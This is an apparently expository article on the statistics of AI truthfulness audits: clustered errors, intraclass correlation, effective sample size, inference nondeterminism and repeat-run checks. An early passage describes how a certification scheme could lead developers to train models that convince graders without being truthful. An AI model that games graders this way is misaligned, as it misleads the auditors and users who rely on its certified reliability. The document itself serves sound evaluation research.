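# Clustered errors, random variation and configuration dependence in audits of AI truthfulness

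## What a truthfulness audit measures and why its answers are not independent

A truthfulness audit measures how often an AI system gives false answers. The systems here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An auditor draws a set of questions, asks the model each one, grades every answer as true or false, and computes the falsehood rate, the share of answers that are false. If the rate is far enough below an agreed threshold, the auditor can issue a certificate, which is a published statement that a named system met the threshold under stated conditions.

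The idea of certifying AI systems for truthfulness comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021). Social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud already govern human truthfulness, and Evans and colleagues argued that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards than people. They proposed that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Certification bodies would judge whether a system met the standard, and one measure would be its average number of falsehoods over a distribution of inputs.

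The reply *truthfulness standards and credibility*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that any such scheme can only reward answers that its graders find credible, even if its standard aims at truth. A developer who trains a system to pass will therefore train it to convince those graders, which may not make it truthful. Statistics cannot fix this problem, because the margin of error only accounts for chance in which questions the auditor drew and which answers the model gave.

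### The 5,000-answer example

A prompt is the text that a user sends to the model. The service's operator usually places a system prompt before it, with standing instructions such as "answer briefly and cite a source". The model then generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It normally picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. A session is one conversation, in which later answers can depend on earlier ones.

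Suppose an auditor draws 500 prompts and collects 10 answers to each, each in a new session. Graders mark 100 of the 5,000 answers as false, so the observed falsehood rate is 2%. The auditor wants to certify that the rate is below 3%.

The 2% is an estimate, and another run with other prompts might have given 1.7% or 2.4%. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate. For answers that are either true or false, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula, √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of observations. Here that is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000), or 0.20 percentage points.

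A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, in this case from 1.61% to 2.39%. The 95% describes the method. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *What are confidence intervals?*, if someone sampled the same population many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With an upper limit of 2.39%, the system seems to pass easily.

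That calculation assumes that the 5,000 answers are independent, meaning that whether one answer is false gives no information about any other. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. The 100 false answers could come from 100 prompts that each went wrong once, or from 10 prompts that went wrong all ten times. The falsehood rate is 2% either way, but in the second case it would vary much more from one sample of prompts to another. A sample with 5 such prompts would have given 1%, and a sample with 15 would have given 3%.

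The same contrast shows why auditors must say what they counted. In one case 20% of the prompts produced at least one false answer, and in the other 2% did. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found this ambiguity between counting prompts and counting responses in a harmfulness test that Anthropic reported for its older model Claude 2. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. Four out of 328 gives a sound interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

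### Four levels at which answers share errors

Answers can be wrong together because they share a prompt, a prompt family, a session or a configuration.

Repeated answers to one prompt draw on the same knowledge. If a model has learned the wrong year for a minor treaty and is asked for it ten times, most of its answers will give that year, and the tenth will add little to the first nine. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one set of test items, ten repeated judgments by a language model provided only as much information as between one and two independent judgments.

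A prompt family is a group of prompts with a common origin, such as paraphrases of one question, translations, or questions written from one document. The 2,500 questions in the mathematics test MGSM are 250 problems put into several languages, and a model that cannot solve a problem in English will often fail in Thai as well. A common origin can also be less visible. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, the 250 items on factual accuracy come from only 125 records in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each record supplied one accurate and one inaccurate statement. Recomputing the intervals with the source record as the unit changed none of the paper's conclusions, so a common origin is a reason to check for shared errors but does not prove that they are large. Auditors should still count origins. According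 to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), an evaluated set often has just two to ten sources.

Within a session, an early mistake can lead to later ones. A model that names the wrong founder of a company in its second answer may then give that person's birthplace and career in the third and fourth, and graders will mark all three as false. The 5,000-answer example avoids this by opening a new session for each answer, which an audit of long conversations cannot do.

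The configuration is everything besides the question that shapes the answer: the model version, the serving software, the decoding settings, the system prompt, any documents the system retrieves and any tools it can use. An outdated database can cause errors across hundreds of otherwise unrelated prompts. This level differs from the others in an audit of one configuration, because all 5,000 answers then belong to a single cluster. Such an audit cannot show how much the rate would change under another system prompt or database. Collecting more answers from the same configuration or computing a wider interval from the existing ones would not solve this, so the certificate can apply only to the configuration that the auditor ran.

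### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

Statisticians worked out how to handle such data long before language models existed, largely for surveys and for medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. They call a group of observations that tend to go the same way a cluster. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the correlation between two observations from one cluster. Kerry and Bland (1998), in *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, express it as a ratio of variances, variance being the average squared distance from the mean:

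ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

ρ is 0 when all clusters have the same underlying rate and 1 when the observations within each cluster are identical. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. For clusters of equal size m, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate.

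In a hypothetical audit of 10 prompts with 10 answers each, 20 of the 100 answers are false. How precisely the audit estimates the error rate on similar prompts depends on whether the false answers are spread across the 10 prompts or concentrated in a few.

| How often each prompt brings a false answer | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten prompts: 20% of the time | 0 | 1 | 100 |
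| Four prompts: half the time; six prompts: never | 0.375 | 4.4 | 23 |
| Two prompts: every time; eight prompts: never | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, four prompts have a failure rate of 0.5 and six have a rate of 0. The average rate is 0.2, so the variance between prompts is (4 × 0.3² + 6 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.06. The variance within a prompt is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when its rate is 0.5 and zero when its rate is 0, which averages to 0.10. The correlation is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.10) = 0.375. With ten answers per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.375, or about 4.4, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as 23 independent ones.

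Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. With a ρ of only 0.017, the 128 patients provided as much information as 84 independent patients, and a journal rejected the trial's paper for lack of statistical power. In studies of people, ρ usually lies between 0.01 and 0.02, but it is many times higher when a language model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

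This mistake still occurs in AI audits. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in Google's Gemini models, treated 8,830 responses as independent in its statistical tests. They all came from the same 350 prompts, put to eight model variants under three sets of safety instructions. The researchers later measured a correlation of 0.171 between responses to the same prompt, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716 and would make the correct intervals about 2.3 times as wide. They kept their conclusions because the direction of every main effect did not change after the correction. But the same correction could change whether a system is certified as "below 3%", because that depends on where the interval ends.

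Clustering hurts some calculations but not others. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models mention individual people by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. For estimating overall rates and comparing prompts, the 2,400 responses provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. But the shared prompts helped in comparing the four models, because each model answered the same easy and hard cases.

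### These prompts, or the questions they stand for

An auditor might claim that a system gives false answers less than 3% of the time. Before computing any interval, the auditor has to decide whether this claim is about the 500 prompts tested or the much larger population of questions they came from.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. A falsehood rate can be split the same way. The best estimate of both rates is often the same, 2% in the running example, but the intervals differ because only the generalized rate treats the choice of test items as random.

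For a claim about only these 500 prompts, the set of prompts is fixed, so the only random variation comes from the tokens the model happened to pick. If the model gave the same ten answers every time, no uncertainty would remain. For a claim about the population the prompts were drawn from, the auditor must also allow for the chance that another draw would have included more or fewer hard questions. Collecting ten answers per prompt reduces the uncertainty from token sampling but not the uncertainty from drawing the prompts.

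Suppose, for illustration, that ρ is 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. The variance of a single answer is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, with 0.0098 between prompts and 0.0098 within them. The variance of the estimate is 0.0098 / 5,000 for these prompts only. For the population of prompts, it is (0.0098 + 0.0098 / 10) / 500, following Miller, who treats the questions as random draws from a "super-population".

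| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: 5,000 independent answers | 0.20 | 1.61% to 2.39% |
| Claim about these 500 prompts | 0.14 | 1.73% to 2.27% |
| Claim about the wider population | 0.46 | 1.09% to 2.91% |

The naive interval is too wide for the claim about the fixed prompts and far too narrow for the claim about the population. The system still passes on the population claim, but the upper limit is now 0.09 percentage points below the 3% threshold, compared with 0.61 in the naive calculation. A somewhat higher correlation would raise the limit above 3%.

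The choice also affects real results. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, charts results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. The summary also illustrates the correlation with two reasoning tasks on which the tested models had the same average score, roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more from question to question. On judging whether arguments are logically valid, more of the variation was between repeated attempts at the same question. A given number of repeated answers therefore gives less information about the wider population of table problems than about that of logic problems.

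A claim about fixed prompts can be the right one, for instance when a regulator prescribes a list of questions and wants to know how the system does on that list. Most public claims are broader. Someone who reads "below 3%" will assume it covers their own questions, which are almost certainly not among the 500. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing language models that sort research papers, asks researchers to be very clear about which population an interval applies to. In its example, a team checks a model on a random subset of abstracts before using it on the rest. The interval is useful to that team only as an estimate for the abstracts that nobody checked.

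The 500 prompts in the running example likewise stand for the questions that users bring to the system. The claim about those questions holds only if the auditor drew the prompts at random from them, or from something very similar. If a small team made up the prompts, the interval describes the questions that this team tends to invent. Kaur shows that, in principle, even a perfect test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use when failures concentrate on a kind of input that is rare in the test and common in use.

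## Why the same prompt gives different answers

Repeated answers differ partly because tokens are chosen at random. Switching off the random choice makes the answers more alike but often not identical, because the scores behind each choice also depend slightly on what else the server is processing. An auditor using a public interface has some control over the random choice but almost none over the server.

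### From scores to a sampled token

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the top token. A high temperature narrows them.

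Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed, and the model has three candidate years. For simplicity, assume that each year is one token and that all other tokens have negligible scores.

| Token | Score | T = 0 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 2.0 | 100% | 64.6% | 57.4% |
| 1922 | 1.5 | 0% | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| 1912 | 0.0 | 0% | 3.7% | 7.8% |

The formula cannot produce the T = 0 column because it would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software usually treats this setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This makes the answer stable but not necessarily true. If the treaty dates from 1922, every answer at T = 0 is false.

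Many services also apply top-p truncation, which keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as it takes for their probabilities to add up to at least a chosen share p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the years 1921 and 1922 add up to 92.2%, so the software removes 1912 and rescales the other two to 62.2% and 37.8%.

The computer chooses by generating a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1 without truncation, a number below 0.574 gives 1921, a number from 0.574 to 0.922 gives 1922, and anything higher gives 1912. A draw of 0.60 therefore produces 1922. At T = 0.7, the range for 1921 extends to 0.646, so the same draw produces 1921. The numbers come from a formula that imitates chance, starting from a value called the seed. Reusing a seed repeats the same draws, which give the same answer if the probabilities are also exactly the same.

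### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

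The variation begins with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in a different order slightly changes the total. A language model computes very long sums like this for every token.

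The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch, to make full use of their graphics processors (GPUs). The GPU programs that do the sums, called kernels, divide the work according to batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, two parts of the GPU share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). When it holds four, each part has enough work to do whole sums, so one part adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits. Users cannot see the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

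Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the same question under other running conditions, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding then picks a different word, and every later token builds on it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers one at a time, then again under a load of six requests per second. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most of the remaining tokens differed too.

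A server that received exactly the same batch again would return exactly the same scores. Thinking Machines points out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. Yuan and colleagues give an older explanation for the variation, in which thousands of parallel processes on the GPU finish in an unpredictable order, so their results are also added in an unpredictable order, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. But adding numbers in order of arrival requires a special operation, the atomic add, which language models normally do not use when generating text.

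The older account explains why the order of addition matters, and it applies to programs that use atomic adds, including some used in training. It does not explain why a server that can reproduce its own results gives its users different answers, but the batch account does. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports a direct check in which each test sequence was run twice alone and then in a batch. The top-ranked token never changed between the two solo runs, but it sometimes changed in the batch. Another type of GPU or a new software version can also change the order of the additions, so batches are not the only cause.

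### How far the text and the score move

To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16, and in the 32-bit format FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models on two mathematics tests.

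| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME'24 has only 30. As a reasoning model, the DeepSeek model also writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it has more chances to diverge.

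Its MATH500 results are more useful to an auditor. In BF16, the text differed between set-ups on over 90% of the problems, but accuracy varied by only about one point. An answer that becomes wrong can cancel out one that becomes right, so an auditor has to compare verdicts prompt by prompt to find out how many changed.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) put exam questions to four models on four types of GPU, 50 times each, in batches with other randomly chosen questions, and tracked the token probabilities. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01%. Those that moved noticeably were mostly between 20% and 80%, which follows from the softmax formula. If there are only two possible tokens and the gap between their scores grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to 52.5%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.1%. So a change of batch will not alter a date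 that the model gives with near certainty, but it may alter one that the model is unsure of.

In a test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, processing prompts in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed a small model's top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes occurred where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. At 0.19% per token, a 300-token answer would have a 43% chance of at least one change if the changes were independent.

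Studies differ on how batch size affects variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect between batch sizes of 2 and 64. The three studies measured different quantities on different models, so auditors have no simple correction for batch size.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the variation can disappear at certain sequence lengths and batch sizes. With sequences of 384 tokens, batching altered the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. With 512 tokens, it altered nothing at any batch size they tried. A check that uses prompts of only one length could therefore make a nondeterministic server look deterministic.

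### Remedies and what they cost

Setting a seed is easy, but it fixes only the random draws. Some interfaces also lack the option. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), a study that used commercial models, reports that OpenAI's interface did not offer a seed at the time. Hydari and Iqbal note that providers that do offer one may promise only a best effort at repeatable output, because the servers behind the interface can change.

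Higher precision makes near-ties less likely to flip. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, FP32 cut the share of MATH500 problems with diverging texts from over 90% to 2.2%, but it doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and computes in 32 bits. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Using them, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 identical texts about Feynman. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after the company improved one component. Zhao and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown, from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds for one generation step with 32 requests. Their own system, CoRun, takes 32.6 milliseconds. It fills every batch up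 to the same size during generation, so the fast standard kernels keep the same order of addition.

Another approach is to generate text quickly and check it afterwards. LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, generates tokens as usual and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. It keeps the tokens that match and regenerates the text from the first mismatch. It does this only for requests that need identical output. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which had to be deterministic, the serving program SGLang slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second because its deterministic mode applied to all 11, while LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens per second.

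Developers can also train a model to have fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty during training whenever the top two scores were too close. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed in a batch was 38.1%, compared with 53.8% after ordinary training on the same problems. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the penalty didn't help on programming tasks. The remaining changes happened at score gaps as wide as before, so the method makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. The models were tiny by current standards, with about half a billion parameters or fewer.

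A provider's claim to run in deterministic mode needs checking too. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, in two versions each. The tests varied the batch size, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier computations. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions gave identical scores in every comparison. For Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A mismatch in the scores does not always change a token, but it breaks the guarantee. Even for a system that works as designed, Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only while the hardware, software, number format and division of work across GPUs stay the same.

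### What an auditor can control

Most of these remedies are available only to whoever runs the servers.

| Source of variation | Auditor using a public interface | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Can set the temperature, often top-p, sometimes a seed | Can fix the draws completely |
| Model version | Can request a dated version if one exists | Can keep that version unchanged |
| Batch size and kernels | No control | Can run a deterministic mode |
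| Number format and GPUs | No control | Can fix and disclose them |
| Hidden instructions and routing | No control | Can fix and log them |

An auditor can control every source of variation by running a model with public weights on private hardware. But the results apply to that set-up, which may differ from the service people use.

### The repeat-run check

An auditor who cannot control the server can still measure its effect by sending the same prompts at different hours. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o, at temperature 1, the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. The average score showed no long-term trend, but about 20% of its variance followed regular cycles. Those cycles alone moved the score by up to 14% of the full scale.

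One study suggests that providers may save computing power at busy times, for instance by sending requests to a compressed version of the model, but it did not test this. Its evidence for a daily rhythm is also indirect, because it found no clear 24-hour cycle, only cycles of similar length that it interprets as a daily pattern that changes over the week. *Agents of Discovery* found fairly stable results from GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Both studies used a single task, so an auditor cannot use either to predict how another system will behave.

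The 5,000-answer example already includes ten answers to each of 500 prompts, so the check requires only a different schedule:

1. Fix the wording of the prompts, the system prompt, the settings and the dated model version. Include prompts that lead to short and long answers.
2. Choose five times, such as a weekday morning, afternoon, evening and night, and a weekend afternoon. At each time, send every prompt twice, in random order and in new sessions.
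3. Save each answer with its time, its settings and any version label that the service returns.
4. Grade the answers without telling the graders when the model produced them. Give identical texts the same grade, and have the graders mark some answers twice to see how consistent they are.
5. Compare every pair of answers to the same prompt. The text-change rate is the share of pairs whose wording differs. The verdict-change rate is the share in which one answer is true and the other false.

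Suppose an audit runs 500 prompts ten times each and finds 100 false answers. The ten answers to each prompt form 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 pairs in total. If the false answers come from 20 prompts that each went wrong five times, each of those prompts has 25 pairs with different verdicts. That makes 500 such pairs, a verdict-change rate of 2.2%. If the false answers come from 10 prompts that went wrong every time, the verdict-change rate is zero. The text-change rate could be above 90% in both cases.

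To find out whether the time of day matters, the auditor compares pairs of answers from the same time with pairs from different times. If verdicts change about equally often in both groups, there is little sign that the time matters. If they change more often between times, the falsehood rate probably depends on when people use the service, and the audit should spread its questions over the day as users do. Small differences are weak evidence, because each of the five times will produce only about 20 false answers.

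A smaller run, repeating perhaps 50 prompts at temperature 0, tests whether anyone could reproduce the audit word for word. If the answers to the same prompt differ, nobody can expect to reproduce the audit exactly, even with the same settings. If they all match, the server may be deterministic, or its load may have been light enough for it to process the prompts in similar batches each time. Identical answers would not make the estimated falsehood rate any more precise.

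## Repeated answers to one prompt: how much they add and how many to draw

An auditor who wants more data can write new prompts or ask the old ones again. Asking again takes less work, because someone has already written each question and looked up the true answer. But it only averages out the randomness in the model's answers to those prompts, and doesn't reduce the sampling error from having drawn those prompts rather than others.

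### How the variance splits

Each prompt i has a failure rate pᵢ, the share of false answers the auditor would get by asking it over and over. The falsehood rate μ is the average of pᵢ over all the prompts the audit could have drawn.

Score a false answer as 1 and a true one as 0. If the auditor draws one prompt at random and collects one answer, the variance of the score is μ(1 − μ). It has two parts:

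- The variance between prompts, B, is the variance of pᵢ. It is large if some prompts fail far more often than others.
- The variance within a prompt, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is large if many prompts sometimes bring a true answer and sometimes a false one.

The average of pᵢ² is B + μ², so W = μ − μ² − B and B + W = μ(1 − μ). The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of this total variance that lies between prompts, so B = ρμ(1 − μ) and W = (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ).

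Now let the auditor draw N prompts and collect K answers to each. Averaging the K answers divides W by K, because the model picks its tokens afresh each time. It leaves B as it was, because all K answers share the same pᵢ. Averaging over the N prompts then divides both parts by N:

variance of the estimated rate = μ(1 − μ)/N × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

*Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same formula for benchmark scores, using slightly different symbols. The bracketed term cannot fall below ρ, however large K becomes. K answers to one prompt have an effective sample size of K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent answers, which never exceeds 1/ρ.

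| ρ | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | Limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

In the 5,000-answer example with ρ = 0.5, the standard error was 0.46 percentage points. Asking each of the 500 prompts a thousand times instead of ten would only lower it to 0.44.

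Miller works through a case in which the questions' success rates range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Two answers per question cut the variance of the estimate by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it falls more slowly, by 18% with two answers and by at most 42%. An even spread implies that the model is wrong half the time, and no system being considered for a certificate would be wrong that often. The example therefore shows how the returns shrink, but its ρ is not suitable for planning an audit.

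### Two systems with the same falsehood rate

Suppose System A is always wrong on 2% of prompts and never wrong on the rest, while System B is wrong 2% of the time on every prompt. Both have a falsehood rate of 2%, so an audit that draws ten answers to each of 500 prompts would find about 100 false answers from either system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 1 | 0 |
| Typical result | 10 prompts with ten false answers each | 83 prompts with one false answer, 8 with two or more |
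| Standard error (points) | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 95% interval around 2% | 0.77% to 3.23% | 1.61% to 2.39% |

With a threshold of 3%, only System B passes. For System A, nine of every ten answers added no information, so the audit is only as precise as one that asked each of the 500 prompts once. For System B, another answer to the same prompt is as informative as an answer to a new one. The auditor could even have asked a single prompt 5,000 times, although nobody would have known beforehand that this was safe.

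The difference also matters to users. Someone who doubts an answer from System B can ask three times and take the majority answer, which is false only about 0.1% of the time. If System A gives a false answer, asking again produces the same one.

If the auditor collects one answer per prompt, the two systems produce the same kind of data, so the auditor can't tell them apart. The margin of error is still correct, because with K = 1 the bracket in the formula equals 1 whatever ρ is. But estimating ρ requires at least two answers to some of the prompts.

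When the falsehood rate μ is low, ρ is roughly the share of false answers that would be false again on a second try. If one answer to a prompt is false, the chance that another answer to the same prompt is also false is μ + ρ(1 − μ). With a falsehood rate of 2% and a ρ of 0.5, that chance is 51%.

The repeat-run check gives an estimate directly. The verdict-change rate, which is the share of answer pairs with one true and one false answer, equals 2W on average. Therefore

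ρ = 1 − verdict-change rate / (2μ(1 − μ))

In the earlier example, 20 prompts that each went wrong half the time gave a rate of 2.2%, so ρ is 1 − 0.0222/0.0392, or 0.43.

Real models make both kinds of error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models from the Qwen and Llama families science and trivia questions. When a model's temperature-0 answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5, and they called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer of the other errors. These are older models and the study does not report ρ, but the result suggests that a good system's remaining errors may look more like System A's.

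The same study suggests that grading only the prompts whose answers disagree, to save work, can miss self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that flags an answer when repeated samples differ in meaning. With Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on self-consistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

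### Why pooling all the answers is wrong

The naive calculation pools all the answers and divides μ(1 − μ) by their total number, NK. The formula above reduces to this only when ρ is 0, as it is for System B. For System A, with ten answers per prompt, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

Collecting more answers to each prompt makes the mistake worse, because the naive standard error shrinks towards zero as K grows while the real one levels off. An auditor could report as small a margin of error as they liked by asking the same 500 prompts often enough. Miller therefore calls the pooled standard error "inconsistent" in the statistical sense, meaning that it does not approach the right value as data accumulate.

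Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect on 99 recent programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times each under two prompt wordings. The pooled interval was typically half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, compared with 93% to 96% for intervals that kept each problem's runs together.

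The remedy is to compute the share of false answers for each prompt and treat those N shares as the data. Their spread includes B and the remaining part of W, so the auditor can calculate the correct standard error without knowing ρ.

It is easy to use the wrong formula for the margin of error. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, asked eight AI systems 50 factual questions, 64 times each. Their methods section prints the pooled formula, which treats every answer as independent and would give GPT-5 with web search a margin of ±1.5 percentage points. The margin in their results is about ±8.5 points, which fits how much the average score varied between questions.

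### What ρ has turned out to be

The measurements by Mustahsan and colleagues are the closest available to a truthfulness audit. Their questions come from FRAMES, a test that requires systems to combine facts from several documents. They found that ρ ranged from 0.50 for GPT-5 with web search to 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search. Even 64 answers to a question therefore gave no more information than two independent answers would.

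These figures are a limited guide. The systems were wrong on 23% to 66% of answers, far above the rates in a certificate, and ρ may differ when the error rate is 2%. The researchers also counted timeouts as wrong answers and used a language model as the grader. If timeouts and grading errors occur at random, they add to W and make ρ look lower than it is for the answers themselves.

Accuracy does not predict ρ either. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy and the lowest ρ. On the hardest level of GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, GPT-5 was again more accurate than GPT-4o, but its ρ was higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.30. On programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found ρ values from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. About 80% of the problems either passed on all five runs or failed on all five, so there was little random variation for repeated runs to average out.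 Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have lowered ρ.

Other published values come from tasks other than answering factual questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* covers 52,500 judgments by seven models with public weights on whether another model's response agrees with a reference answer, so it measured how consistently models grade. It calculated ρ separately for correct and incorrect responses so that the difference between the two groups would not inflate it. On the main set of items, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, and ten repeated verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most consistent model under the standard prompt, going from ten verdicts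 to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent verdicts only from 1.116 to 1.123. Model size made no apparent difference.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar values when two small OpenAI models scored the quality of answers to 29 questions 50 times. ρ was 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other. Both studies matter to an auditor who uses a language model as the grader, because asking it several times removes some of its random errors but does not correct its consistent ones.

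The lowest ρ, 0.258, comes from *Who Gets Named*, the July 2026 study of named individuals, and gives a design effect of 5.90 for 20 answers per prompt. But those answers came from four models, which named someone in from 9% to 38% of their answers. Differences between models count as variation within a prompt, which lowers ρ, so ρ would probably be higher for repeated answers from one model. The design effect also varied widely within the study, from 2.31 for prompts about Poland to 8.86 for prompts about the Baltic countries.

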